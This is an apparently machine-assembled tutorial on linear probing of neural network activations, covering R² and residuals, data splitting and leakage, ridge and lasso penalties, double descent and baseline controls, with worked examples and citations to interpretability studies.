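# Linear readouts of hand-crafted concepts from neural networks, and how to interpret the residual

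## What a linear readout tests

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results on. The numbers that an intermediate layer computes for a given input are its activations. If a layer has 500 activations, each input becomes a list of 500 numbers, or equivalently a vector h in 500-dimensional space. The people who build a network choose how it learns but not what its activations stand for, and the activations in the finished network are unlabeled.

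A linear readout checks a network's activations for something that people already know how to describe. The researcher first writes down a designed concept, a function c that assigns a value to every input. It might be the loudness of a recording, the mass of a spray of particles, or a chess engine's king-safety score, which researchers have looked for inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researcher then runs many inputs through the network, records the activations h at one layer, and fits a set of weights w, one for each activation, and a constant b so that w·h + b comes as close as possible to c. The network itself does not change. Much of the literature calls this a linear probe.

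The usual reference for the method is Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained the probes to predict the same image classes the network was learning, but noted that any other set of labels would work. Over the next three years, researchers found that such probes could recover many grammatical and other properties from language networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount this history and warn that it is still easy to conclude too much from the mere presence of information in a network.

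### A worked example

Suppose a network reads restaurant reviews and predicts how many stars the reviewer gave. One of its layers has only two activations, h₁ and h₂. The designed concept is the number of words of praise in the review, counted from a list that a person wrote. Four reviews give these numbers:

| Review | h₁ | h₂ | Praise words (c) | Readout (3h₁ + 4h₂ + 0.5) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
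| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

The weights 3 and 4 and the constant 0.5 give the smallest possible mean squared error. The residual is the concept's true value minus the readout's prediction. The residual loss is the mean of the squared residuals, here 0.25.

Whether 0.25 is small depends on how much the concept varies in the first place. The four counts have a mean of 4 and a variance of 6.5 (the average of 9, 1, 0 and 16). R² puts the two numbers together:

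R² = 1 − (residual loss ÷ variance) = 1 − 0.25 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.96

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means the readout does no better than always guessing the mean. On inputs not used in the fitting, R² can also be negative. Testing on such inputs is important because fitting three adjustable numbers to four values usually leaves little error, whatever the concept is.

A concept is linearly decodable when a linear readout predicts it to a stated accuracy on a stated distribution of inputs. For example, a readout from one layer of a network might predict the praise count accurately for restaurant reviews but poorly for film reviews. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a statement about linear representation has a definite meaning only once its author has specified the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and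 the dataset.

### Four claims behind the word "encodes"

People who find a high R² often write that the network "encodes" the concept. The word can stand for at least four different claims, and even in the toy example, some of them are true without the others.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, so that someone who knew the activations could work out the concept's value, given enough computation. Suppose h₁ is 1 when the reviewer liked the food and h₂ is 1 when the reviewer liked the service. Let the concept be whether the review is mixed, with the values 0, 1, 1 and 0 for reviews A to D. The two activations determine this value, but the concept is not linearly decodable, because the best linear readout sets both weights to zero and predicts 0.5 for every review, which gives an R² of 0.

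R² directly measures linear decodability. It does not show that the concept has its own direction in activation space, meaning that inputs which differ only in that concept differ in their activations along one common line. Every fit produces a vector w, whether or not the concept has such a direction. In the example, w points along (3, 4), but praise for the food changes h₁ and praise for the service changes h₂. The layer has no separate representation of praise in general, and the readout computes the count by combining the two kinds.

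Lee and colleagues describe Park and colleagues' formal version of this distinction, which separates three statements. The first is that pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", shift the activations within a shared subspace. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the third is that adding a vector to the activations can change it. Park and colleagues proved that the three statements are equivalent under a suitable choice of geometry. Their proof covers only a network's last layer, so it does not show that the statements are equivalent in the middle layers, where researchers fit most readouts.

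*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan and Qiu, 2026) tests for something closer to a dedicated direction for each concept, using six networks trained on heart recordings and 49 standard measurements of the heartbeat. Duan and Qiu point out that a linear probe can establish that a measurement is decodable, but not that a small number of features carry it. They therefore decomposed each layer into a large set of learned features with a sparse autoencoder (a model trained without labels to rebuild activations from a few active directions) and measured how well the single best feature tracked each measurement. In the final layers, the average correlation was between 0.29 and 0.44, depending on the network. A correlation of 0.44 corresponds to an R² of about 0.19, so one feature alone usually tracks a measurement poorly. This is not evidence against linear decodability, since a readout may combine hundreds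 of activations. It also doesn't rule out a dedicated direction that the autoencoder failed to find. A layer can also hold more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

The remaining claim is that the network uses the concept, meaning that its output depends on the quantity the readout recovers. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, Li, Dong and Vesal (2026) give a clear case of a concept that can be decoded but seems not to be used. They fitted readouts for hand-designed acoustic features, such as loudness and pitch, on the voices of 41 speakers and tested them on 10 others. In the final layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a language model that accepts speech, the readouts for pitch level still reached an R² of about 0.5. They then made 100 pairs of clips, each from a single recording, by shifting the pitch far down in one copy and far up in the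 other, and asked the model which clip was higher. It chose correctly 60 times, too few to distinguish from guessing. Human listeners made no mistakes on the sample of pairs they heard.

The experiment shows that a readout can find a quantity that the model fails to report when asked. I would not read this as proof that pitch does nothing in the model, which might use it for something other than answering that question. To learn whether the output depends on the quantity, a researcher needs an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations.

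### Why information is too weak a test, and why the readout is linear

Of these claims, the presence of information is not a useful one to test, because the network's input already contains the information.

The argument rests on mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing B reduces one's uncertainty about A. Suppose Y depends on X, and someone computes Z from Y without looking at X again. The data processing inequality then gives

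I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing can lose information about a concept but cannot create any. The network computes its activations from the input alone, so no layer holds more information about a designed concept than the input does. A designed concept is by definition a function of the input, so the input determines it exactly. For example, the raw text of a restaurant review contains the full praise count, and so does any layer, trained or not, that scrambles the text without losing information.

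A network's layers cannot add information about an image's class beyond what the pixels contain, but they can make that information easier to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion quickly. They measured the effect of layers in ResNet-50, an image classifier, by fitting linear probes for the image classes at successive depths. The probes were wrong 99% of the time on the raw pixels, 76% after seven blocks of layers, and 31% at the last block measured. By then, a weighted sum was enough to extract much of the information about the classes.

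Even untrained layers can make a linear readout easier. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights cut the error of a linear probe from 8% to 2%.

We keep the readout linear to limit how much it can compute for itself, because we want to test how easily a concept can be read from the layer. Hewitt (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, observes that when a layer preserves its input without loss, a complex enough probe can find anything that could be found in the input. He compares this to training a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, which nobody would take to mean that the camera had learned to recognise objects. A flexible readout fitted to a layer of our review network could learn to count words of praise itself, and its low error would mostly reflect that learning. A weighted sum is far less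 able to do this, although with many activations and few examples it can also fit chance patterns.

Linear decodability is also a sensible criterion because the next layer begins by forming weighted sums of the activations, so whatever a linear readout can extract is available to that layer in a single step. The criterion is still a convention, since later layers can compute nonlinear functions of what they receive.

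Hewitt also replaces the vague hypothesis that a network has learned some property with a testable one. A function from a specified family, such as linear functions, should be able to predict the property from the activations, given a specified training procedure and dataset. The prediction should hold on new examples and be better than one made from a baseline representation. An R² reported alone covers only some of these requirements.

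### Human similarity judgements and particle jets

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, applied the method to human judgements of similarity. In an earlier experiment, people had picked the odd one out of three images drawn from 1,854 categories of objects. A statistical model fitted to about 1.5 million of these choices yielded 45 dimensions that explain them, including animals, vehicles and sports. These are designed concepts only in a loose sense, because they were inferred from behaviour rather than written down as functions. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear readout for each dimension to the image representations of dozens of vision networks and tested it on held-out images. For the dimensions that matter most in people's choices, R² was above 0.7 in most of the networks, and it generally fell as the dimensions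 became less important. Vision networks may represent the minor dimensions badly, but there may also be too few images to which those dimensions apply to fit a good readout.

High-energy particle collisions produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, and physicists train networks called jet taggers to recognise which jets came from a top quark. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?*, fitted linear readouts to the final layers of five taggers to predict quantities that physicists had designed by hand long before, each with an exact formula. Across the five taggers, R² ranged from 0.95 to 0.99 for the jet's mass, from 0.93 to 0.97 for τ₁, which measures how widely the jet spreads around a single axis, and from 0.86 to 0.93 for τ₂, the corresponding measure for two axes. It was only 0.49 to 0.61 for the ratio τ₂/τ₁, which physicists use to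 spot jets with two cores.

The low R² for the ratio shows that it is hard to read linearly, but not how much information the taggers contain about it, because a ratio is not a weighted sum of its parts. We could still estimate the ratio by reading out τ₁ and τ₂ separately and dividing one by the other, though the errors in both would carry over.

Agarwal and colleagues could not read a particle's pseudorapidity, a measure of its angle to the beam, from three taggers built so that their output stays the same when the observer's frame of reference changes. R² was between −0.006 and 0 for these taggers, compared with 0.15 and 0.29 for the two ordinary ones. The large residual is good evidence that pseudorapidity is absent from the probed activations, because pseudorapidity depends on the frame and the architecture therefore gives an independent reason to expect its absence.

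All five taggers classify jets about equally well, but the R² of the linear readout for the number of particles in a jet ranges from 0.83 to 0.97. Agarwal and colleagues interpret such differences as reflecting how a network arranges its information, which does not necessarily correspond to how useful that information is for the task.

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed some of the same quantities through the layers of a smaller tagger, fitting on 7,000 jets and testing on 3,000. Jet mass was easy to read almost from the start, with an R² of 0.88 where the particles enter the network and 0.97 one layer later. The R² for the ratio τ₂/τ₁ rose from 0.33 to 0.71 over two layers, as one would expect if the layers were computing something that a weighted sum of the inputs cannot supply. Agarwal and colleagues report an R² of 0.56 for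 that ratio in the final layer of a deeper tagger of the same general design, trained on jets from the same public collection. The two teams used different layers, different ways of summarising a jet's activations and different samples of jets, so neither figure can be treated as a general R² for the ratio in this kind of network.

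## Fitting the readout and reading its training and test residuals

The R² of a readout depends on how the researcher fits and tests it, as well as on the network. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) lists the penalty, the optimiser, early stopping and the train/test split among the choices that can change a probe's result. Mistakes in these choices can make a concept look readable when it is not, or hide a concept that a better fit would find.

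### Recording the activations and splitting the data

Each input has a concept value cᵢ and an activation vector hᵢ. The activation vectors are the rows of a matrix H, which has one column per activation. Here n is the number of examples used for fitting, and p is the number of activations, which is also the number of weights to fit.

The activations should come from the intended layer, with the network running as it does in normal use. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) examined the code behind a study of networks that detect epileptic seizures in EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. For one network, the code took activations from a final layer meant for reconstructing the input signal. It also left on dropout, a training technique that switches off activations at random. Under these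 conditions, a linear readout scored about 65 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Reading the encoder's output instead, with dropout off, raised the score to 92.

The next step is to divide the examples into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing settings such as the penalty, and a test set for the final score. Related examples must go in the same set. Consecutive positions in a chess game differ by a single move, so a random split puts near-copies of training positions into the test set. Splitting by game avoids this problem, as does splitting medical recordings by patient or text by document.

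Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured the effect by training a network to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's disease from 49 people without dementia, using two-second pieces of EEG. When they assigned the pieces to training and test sets at random, test accuracy was 99.8%. When they put all of each person's recordings in the same set, it fell to 53.0%, indistinguishable from guessing. The network had apparently learned to recognise individuals. For seizure detection, the same change lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 65.1%. Only 17 of the 63 published studies they reviewed clearly avoided the problem. Simpler models are also vulnerable. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, splitting the data by child lowered the accuracy of classifiers using hand-designed features by more than 24 percentage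 points.

A bad split can also make a readout look worse than it is. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe to detect when a text contradicts information stored in a language model's weights. The examples came in pairs with nearly identical activations but opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in training and the other in testing, and the probe then tended to give the test example its partner's label, which was wrong. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance, but rose to 0.56 when Yen kept both members of each pair on the same side of the split.

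Grouping affects uncertainty too. A thousand positions from ten games carry much less independent information than a thousand positions each from a different game. Johny and Sankoorikal found that the study they examined tested on only two patients and that one readout scored 41 on the first and 64 on the second. In their own tests, they rotated different patients through the test set and calculated confidence intervals from the five rotations, rather than treating each short recording as an independent observation.

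### Standardising and fitting

Some activations vary over a range of hundreds and others over a range of hundredths. Before fitting with a penalty, researchers usually put them on a common scale:

h̃ᵢⱼ = (hᵢⱼ − mⱼ) ÷ sⱼ

Here mⱼ and sⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of activation j in the training set. The same values are also used for the validation and test sets, so that no information from those sets enters the fit. In cross-validation, where each part of the data serves in turn as the validation set, mⱼ and sⱼ have to be recalculated for each split. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) describes a protocol of this kind, which also keeps all pixels from one image in the same part when the task is to predict a property of each pixel.

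Standardising activations does not change the predictions of ordinary least squares, because the weights can adjust to any change of scale. It matters when the fit includes a penalty, because an activation with a small range needs a larger weight to have the same effect, and the penalty is greater for larger weights. But if an activation hardly varies, dividing by its tiny standard deviation magnifies its noise. The protocol in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) therefore sets the minimum divisor to the larger of 1% of the largest standard deviation and a small fixed number.

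Least squares chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise the training residual loss:

L(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)²

If we subtract the training means from the activations and from the concept values, the constant drops out and the solution is

w = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀc

where c is now the list of all n concept values. The inverse exists only if no activation is an exact linear combination of the others, which requires at least as many examples as activations.

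A ridge penalty adds λ Σⱼ wⱼ² to the loss, where λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The solution becomes

w = (HᵀH + nλI)⁻¹Hᵀc

where I is the identity matrix, and the inverse now always exists. To see what the penalty does, consider the directions in activation space along which the data vary independently, known as principal components. Along a component with variance v, ridge multiplies the least-squares weight by v/(v + λ). With λ = 0.1, a component with variance 10 keeps 99% of its weight and a component with variance 0.01 keeps only 9%. This helps when the low-variance components mostly let the readout fit chance patterns. If the network happens to store the concept along one of them, though, the same penalty will hide it.

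The lasso instead adds the penalty λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|, which sets many weights to exactly zero. It suits a concept that only a few activations encode, and *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used this kind of sparse regression. The lasso often keeps one of several correlated activations and drops the rest, so an activation with zero weight may still be related to the concept.

Both penalties change the direction of w as well as its length. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which studies networks that represent molecules, treats ridge as the better test of how well a chemical property can be predicted. It uses ordinary least squares to find a direction along which to push the activations.

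### Choosing the penalty

Researchers usually choose λ by fitting the readout at a series of values, typically spaced by factors of ten, and keeping the value with the lowest validation loss. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), for example, tests ten values from 0.0001 to 100,000 and then scores the chosen readout directly on the test set. The best value can be very large, so the series should be extended if the chosen value is at its end. Values of λ are not comparable between studies, because some add the penalty to the sum of the squared errors and others to their mean.

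*World Properties without World Models* (2026) chooses λ by a fast form of leave-one-out validation, which predicts each training example from all the others. For ridge and least squares, a formula gives approximately or exactly the same answer without n separate fits. But if positions come from the same chess games, leaving out one position keeps its neighbours in the training data, so we would need to leave out whole games.

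Using the default penalty can make a linear readout much less accurate than it could be. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, fitted linear classifiers to the 1,280 final activations of EfficientNet-B0, an image network, after deliberately making 40% of the training labels wrong. With 4,000 training images and their software's default penalty, the classifier labelled about 50.2% of clean test images correctly. Choosing the penalty on 1,000 clean validation images raised this to 85.9%. The activations were the same in both cases, so a researcher who used only the default would have badly underestimated what a linear readout could extract.

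Comparisons between networks or layers need equal tuning on each side. Johny and Sankoorikal examined a study that had reported that brief further training improved seizure detection by 36.2 points for one network and 29.5 for another. Much of this improvement came from errors in the code, including one that started the further training from random weights. After correcting the errors, Johny and Sankoorikal tried 30 combinations of settings for every readout. The remaining effects ranged from −1.1 to +5.7 points, and none of the positive effects across groups of patients was clearly distinguishable from zero.

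The test set should play no part in any decision about fitting the readout, including the choice of layer. If a researcher tests readouts from 40 layers and reports the best test R², that figure is biased upwards, because the best layer's score is probably due partly to chance. Choosing the layer on validation data and then testing only that layer, once, removes this bias.

### Fitting many concepts at once

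Researchers often have a list of concepts and fit them together. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, write the fit as a single least-squares problem with a matrix of targets, such as the coordinates of an object that a text describes. For K concepts, the total loss is

Σₖ Σᵢ (cᵢₖ − wₖ·hᵢ − bₖ)²

The weights wₖ and constant bₖ for concept k appear only in that concept's part of the sum. Minimising the total is therefore the same as running K separate regressions, so adding a concept cannot change the readout for the others.

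The concepts can still be fitted separately with an ordinary ridge or lasso penalty if λ is fixed in advance, since the penalty is also a sum with one term for each concept. This no longer works when a shared penalty makes each concept's fit depend on the others, for example by forcing them all to use the same small set of activations. Choosing a single λ by the total validation loss also makes the fits depend on each other. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) avoids this by choosing a separate penalty for each target.

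The total loss is a poor summary of the results because the concepts with the largest variance dominate it. Suppose nine concepts have a variance of 1 and the readouts fit them perfectly, while a tenth has a variance of 100 and its readout does no better than guessing the mean. The total variance is 109 and the total residual loss is 100, so

pooled R² = 1 − 100/109 ≈ 0.08

Suppose nine of ten concepts have a variance of 1 and the tenth has a variance of 100. If the readout fits the nine perfectly and the tenth not at all, the pooled R² is 9/109 ≈ 0.08, which looks like an almost complete failure. If it instead fits the tenth perfectly and the other nine not at all, the pooled R² is 100/109 ≈ 0.92. Rescaling every concept to a variance of 1 would change these values to 0.9 and 0.1. Even then, an average cannot show which concepts failed, so the R² of each concept should be reported separately.

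### What least squares gives on pure noise

As a baseline, suppose the target is unrelated to the activations, and each cᵢ is an independent random number with mean zero and variance s². If we fit it by least squares without a penalty, the training loss will be below s², because the weights can always match some of the noise by chance.

We can work out how much by treating the n target values as one vector in n-dimensional space. The predictions that the readout can produce form a p-dimensional subspace, and least squares picks the point in it closest to the target. Noise has an expected squared length of s² in each of the n dimensions. The fit removes the part in p of them, which leaves (n − p)s². Dividing by n gives

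expected training loss = s²(1 − p/n)

*A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021) also derives this result, which holds for activations of any distribution as long as none is a linear combination of the others.

On new examples, the weights that matched the training noise only add error. The expected loss is s², for the new noise, plus the average of (w·h)², for the useless predictions. Given the training activations, the covariance of the weights is s²(HᵀH)⁻¹. If the activations are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, the average of (HᵀH)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1), and the predictions then contribute s²p/(n − p − 1). So

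expected test loss = s²(1 + p/(n − p − 1))

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives this formula for p ≤ n − 2. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) shows that the covariance of the Gaussian activations makes no difference. Both formulas leave out the constant b, which counts as roughly one more weight.

A layer with 256 activations for each of the 64 squares of a chessboard has p = 16,384 activations in total. If a readout is fitted to n = 100,000 positions and the target is pure noise, the expected training loss is 0.836s² and the expected test loss is 1.196s². The training R² is therefore about 0.16 and the test R² about −0.20. Someone who looked only at the training R² might report that the layer weakly represents a concept, even though the target is noise.

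Real activations are not Gaussian, so the test formula is only approximate for them. In simulations with 100 examples and 50 variables, Rosset and Tibshirani found it very accurate for Gaussian variables and for variables with a limited range. With heavy-tailed variables, which occasionally take extreme values, the extra error on new inputs was considerably larger than the formula gives.

The part of a designed concept that a linear readout cannot capture may act like noise in the fit, even though the concept is not random. In the model that Belkin and colleagues analyse, leaving relevant variables out of the regression has the same effect as adding their variance to s². Suppose the best possible linear readout would explain half of a concept's variance and the other half behaved like noise unrelated to the activations. With the same p and n, we would expect a training R² of 0.58 and a test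 R² of 0.40, compared with the true value of 0.5. Dividing the training loss by 1 − p/n corrects for the fitted noise and recovers the true residual, 0.42 ÷ 0.836 ≈ 0.5.

A penalty reduces the gap between training and test loss. For the lasso, the gap depends roughly on the number of nonzero weights. Rosset and Tibshirani cite a result for Gaussian noise and a simplified test that reuses the training inputs with newly drawn noise. In that test, the expected gap is 2s²k/n, where k is the expected number of nonzero weights. If the lasso kept 500 of our 16,384 weights, the gap would be 0.01s², compared with 0.33s² for least squares.

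### More weights than examples

When p is at least n, a readout can normally match every training example exactly, whatever the target is, because it has at least n adjustable weights and only n equations to satisfy. This can fail only if the activation vectors are linearly dependent, for example when two inputs have identical activations but different concept values.

The four restaurant reviews from the earlier example show how this happens. With two activations, the best readout of the praise count left a residual loss of 0.25. Suppose we add a third activation, h₃, that has nothing to do with praise. It is 1 for review B, perhaps because that review mentions parking, and 0 for the others. The readout 4h₁ + 3h₂ − 2h₃ + 1 then gives the exact praise counts of 1, 3, 4 and 8. With four adjustable numbers for four reviews, the readout could fit any four values equally well.

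A training residual of zero is uninformative when a readout has enough weights to fit any training labels, but the test residual can still be useful. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) predicts how often a language model detects each of 500 concepts from vectors of 5,376 numbers. A readout fitted without a penalty could match all 500 rates exactly. The paper's readout used a strong ridge penalty, chosen by cross-validation within each training set, and reached an R² of 0.444 on held-out concepts.

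If p is greater than n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. The usual convention is to take the set with the smallest sum of squares, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that gradient descent starting near zero arrives at the same one. For pure noise and independent Gaussian activations of equal variance, Belkin and colleagues show that its expected test loss is

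s²(1 + n/(p − n − 1)) for p ≥ n + 2

Near p = n the expected test loss is infinite, because the readout has just enough weights to fit every training example, and the fit often requires very large ones. With more activations, the readout can spread the fit over many small weights, which add less error to predictions on new inputs. As p increases, the test loss can fall, rise to a peak near p = n, and fall again, a pattern called double descent. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) proves that this occurs even in ordinary least squares.

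In a probing study, the layer usually fixes p and the researcher chooses n. The peak then appears as n grows, which is the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). The table applies the formulas to our layer with 16,384 activations, for pure noise and for the concept that is half linearly readable. It assumes independent Gaussian activations of equal variance and a fit with no penalty.

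| Examples (n) | Noise: training R² | Noise: test R² | Half-readable concept: training R² | Half-readable concept: test R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | −0.07 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 8,000 | 1 | −0.95 | 1 | −0.23 |
| 20,000 | 0.82 | −4.53 | 0.91 | −1.77 |
| 50,000 | 0.33 | −0.49 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

With 20,000 examples, a concept that is half readable gives a test R² of −1.77, so a negative test R² does not show that the layer contains nothing about the concept. A well-chosen ridge penalty largely prevents such values, since a strong enough penalty shrinks the weights towards zero and brings the test R² back to about 0 even for pure noise. Belkin and colleagues note that the peak disappears with the best penalty. A strongly negative test R² is therefore often a sign of a missing or badly chosen penalty. *Operator-on-F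 complements value-equivalence* (2026) reports such values for some quantities in a layer of 768 activations, and gives them as the reason for adding and tuning a ridge penalty.

Having more weights than examples is still unsafe, despite double descent. On pure noise, the test R² never rises above zero, however many activations we add. When there is a real signal, a fit to a small sample still recovers only part of it. With 1,000 examples, our half-readable concept is almost indistinguishable from noise.

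### Reading the two residuals together

If the training and test residuals are both small, the concept is linearly decodable on the tested distribution, provided that related examples were not divided between the training and test sets. Drawing conclusions about the network from this result requires further comparisons, such as control tasks with randomly assigned answers.

A small training residual with a large test residual usually means the readout has fitted chance patterns. The remedies are more training examples or a stronger penalty. If the gap persists when n is much larger than p and the penalty is well tuned, the test inputs may come from a different distribution. For example, a readout fitted to positions from beginners' games might fail on grandmasters' games. We can check this by holding out some of the beginners' games as a second test set. A small residual there would mean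 the readout works on beginners' games but does not generalize to grandmasters' games.

When both residuals are large, the readout fails even on the examples used to fit it, so overfitting cannot be the main problem. The penalty may be too strong, in which case both residuals will fall as λ is reduced. There may also be a programming error, such as concept values paired with the wrong activations. If n is much larger than p and the residuals stay large with little or no penalty, then no linear readout of these activations predicts the concept well on this distribution. The absence of the concept is only one of several possible reasons for this.

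A large training residual with a small test residual is unusual, because the fit minimises the training loss. It may occur because the test set is very small or lacks a few extreme examples that the training set contains. R² can also differ because its denominator, the concept's variance, differs between the sets. If the residual loss is 0.25 in both sets but the variance is 0.5 in training and 2.5 in testing, R² is 0.5 in training and 0.9 in testing. Reporting the residual loss and the variance alongside R² makes this easy to spot.

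### Learning curves

A single pair of training and test residuals often leaves it unclear whether more data would help. The next step is to plot a learning curve, which shows the test loss against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, recommend averaging over several training sets of each size and choosing the penalty again for each one, since the best penalty can depend strongly on the training set size. If the examples come in groups, such as games or patients, the researcher should add whole groups at each step.

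The plot is easier to interpret with the training loss added. In the table, the training and test R² of the half-readable concept are 0.66 and 0.26 with 50,000 examples, 0.58 and 0.40 with 100,000, and 0.51 and 0.49 with a million. They are converging on 0.5 from opposite sides. If the two curves are still far apart at the largest sample, the test residual mostly reflects a shortage of data, and you can conclude little about the layer from a low test R². Once they have met and levelled off, more examples of the same kind will not help, and the remaining error is close to the best a linear readout can do. A penalty may make the curves level off at a higher error than necessary, so it is worth repeating the largest fit with a weaker penalty.

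A positive control, a target that a working probe should find, also helps show whether a poor result comes from the fitting. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, used such controls in a study of whether language models represent options they do not choose. The probe passed the controls, but when it had to tell which of two unchosen options could be continued, its accuracy was 0.521, too close to the 0.5 expected from guessing to count as a detection. Sion does not conclude that the model lacks such representations, because a failure to detect something is evidence only about the probe and cases tested, and depends on the probe's sensitivity and the amount of data.

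With unlimited data and no penalty, the curves approach the population residual, which is the smallest mean squared error that any w and b could achieve over the whole distribution of inputs. If this residual is not zero, no exact linear relation between the activations and the concept holds on that distribution. A linear readout might still be accurate enough for most purposes, and an exact linear relation might hold on a narrower set of inputs. The activations might also determine the concept nonlinearly, as they did for the mixed reviews. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* similarly interprets its probes' low scores as evidence that the information is poorly accessible to that type of probe, not that it is missing.

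A small sample can rule out an exact linear relation. If one existed, least squares without a penalty would leave a training residual of zero on any set of examples, apart from rounding error. The residual loss of 0.25 on our four reviews therefore shows that the praise count is not an exact linear function of the two original activations.

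## What a small residual shows, and the controls it needs

If a linear readout predicts a designed concept with an R² of 0.9 on properly separated test examples, the concept is linearly decodable. Researchers usually want to conclude that the network also learned the concept. This requires ruling out four other explanations for the high R², each with its own baseline: the concept was easy to read from the input, almost any large network would make it readable, the readout learned the concept by itself, or the readout tracks something simpler that tends to occur with the concept.

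| Baseline | What the researcher fits | What a similarly high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | The same concept, from the input instead of the activations | The concept was easy to read before the network did anything |
| Untrained network | The same concept, from the same architecture with random weights | The architecture makes the concept readable without training |
| Random targets | Arbitrary answers, from the same activations | The readout can learn arbitrary rules |
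| Simpler concept | The same concept, from a correlated quantity alone | The readout may only track the simpler quantity |

### The raw input

The praise count in the restaurant example is an exact linear function of how often each word occurs in a review, with a weight of 1 for words on the list and 0 for all others. A linear readout from word counts therefore has an R² of 1, which no network layer can beat. A high R² from the network would show that it had kept the count in a linearly readable form, but not that it had computed anything.

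A readout can also score well by detecting a less obvious cue in the input. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) discusses readouts that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. If the questions are either easy ones about older events or ones about events after the model's training data ends, the model gets most of the older ones right and the newer ones wrong, so a readout that only detects the mention of a recent year will score well. The paper's remedy is to add obscure older questions that the model gets wrong, and to compare the readout with a classifier that sees only features of the question, such as its year, subject, length and keywords. Only the readout's margin over that classifier counts as evidence of information inside the model.

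Some readouts do meet this standard. *Structured but Silent* (2026) fitted readouts to Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a query calls for, and tested them on 220 queries with misleading wording. The readouts were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers that used only the text.

But the baseline has to be strong. *World Properties without World Models* repeated a study that had read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama-2. Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.88 on held-out places. On the same places, fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur near each other, reached about 0.5 when averaged over the words in a place's name. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles reached 0.79 on the places that had one, compared with 0.89 to 0.90 for Llama-2. This comparison somewhat favors the article vectors, because they are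 already matched to the right place, while the language model has to identify the place from its name. Still, most of Llama-2's R² could be reached without a network that processes the name.

The same paper shows how a weak baseline can mislead. In a study of sentences about pain, keyword counts separated painful situations from controls with a score of 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language models scored 0.91 or more, which had seemed to rule out vocabulary as the explanation. But averaged word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore requires a comparison with the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface differences in the text.

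### Random targets and control tasks

The simplest way to make a random target is to shuffle the concept values among the training examples. The researcher then refits the readout and tests it. The test score should fall to chance, and a score well above chance suggests a bug or a leak between training and test data.

A readout can pass this check and still fail others. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared readouts from five language models against several controls. The readouts consistently beat the shuffled-label control, which stayed near chance. But only three of the models had readouts that, across most layers, also beat a classifier that used only the words of the text.

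Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a harder kind of random target, which a readout can learn and carry over to new examples. They worked with ELMo, an early language network, on the standard problem of labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label, drawn with roughly the same frequencies as the real ones. They used that label wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence.

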